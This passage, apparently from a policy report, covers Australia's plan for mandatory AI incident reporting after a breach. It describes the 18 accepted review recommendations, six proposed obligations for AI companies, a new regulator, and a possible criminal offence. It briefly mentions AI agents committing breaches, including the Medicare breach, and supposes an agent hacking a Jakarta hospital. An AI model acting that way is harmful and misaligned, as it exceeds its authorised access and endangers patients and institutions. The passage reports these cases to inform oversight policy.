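Australia responded to the breach by planning a domestic duty to report AI incidents. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that the government had commissioned in September. The government published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

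Albanese described the reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents as mandatory, but the recommendation only tells the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it sets no rule or start date. The planned duty will therefore depend on legislation that the government intends to introduce in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that whether to report is currently their decision.

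The government is considering six obligations for AI companies:

- keeping safety controls in place throughout development and use
- identifying and managing serious risks
- notifying the government of incidents promptly
- allowing independent evaluations of their models
- publishing safety frameworks
- responding to changes in standards and rules

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties and conduct its own evaluations. Officials will also examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that took no reasonable measures to stop its model from causing harm. According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, though the length of the reporting period is unclear.

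Press accounts of the recommendations mention no existing international framework, such as the OECD's definitions or the EU code. Several of the six obligations resemble those in the EU code and SB 53, but "misaligned behaviour" is closer to OpenAI's own reporting scheme than to the OECD's harm-based definition of an incident. A duty to report misaligned behaviour would cover the Medicare breach, even though the breach seems to have exposed no patient records.

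Albanese said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set a proper way to notify the government of incidents. That should at least replace the public inbox, and the standards could also adopt the OECD's fields. But an Australian duty covers only what a company tells the Australian government. If an Australian developer's AI agent hacked a hospital in Jakarta, Indonesia would still need Australia to pass the report on, and none of the six obligations covers that.
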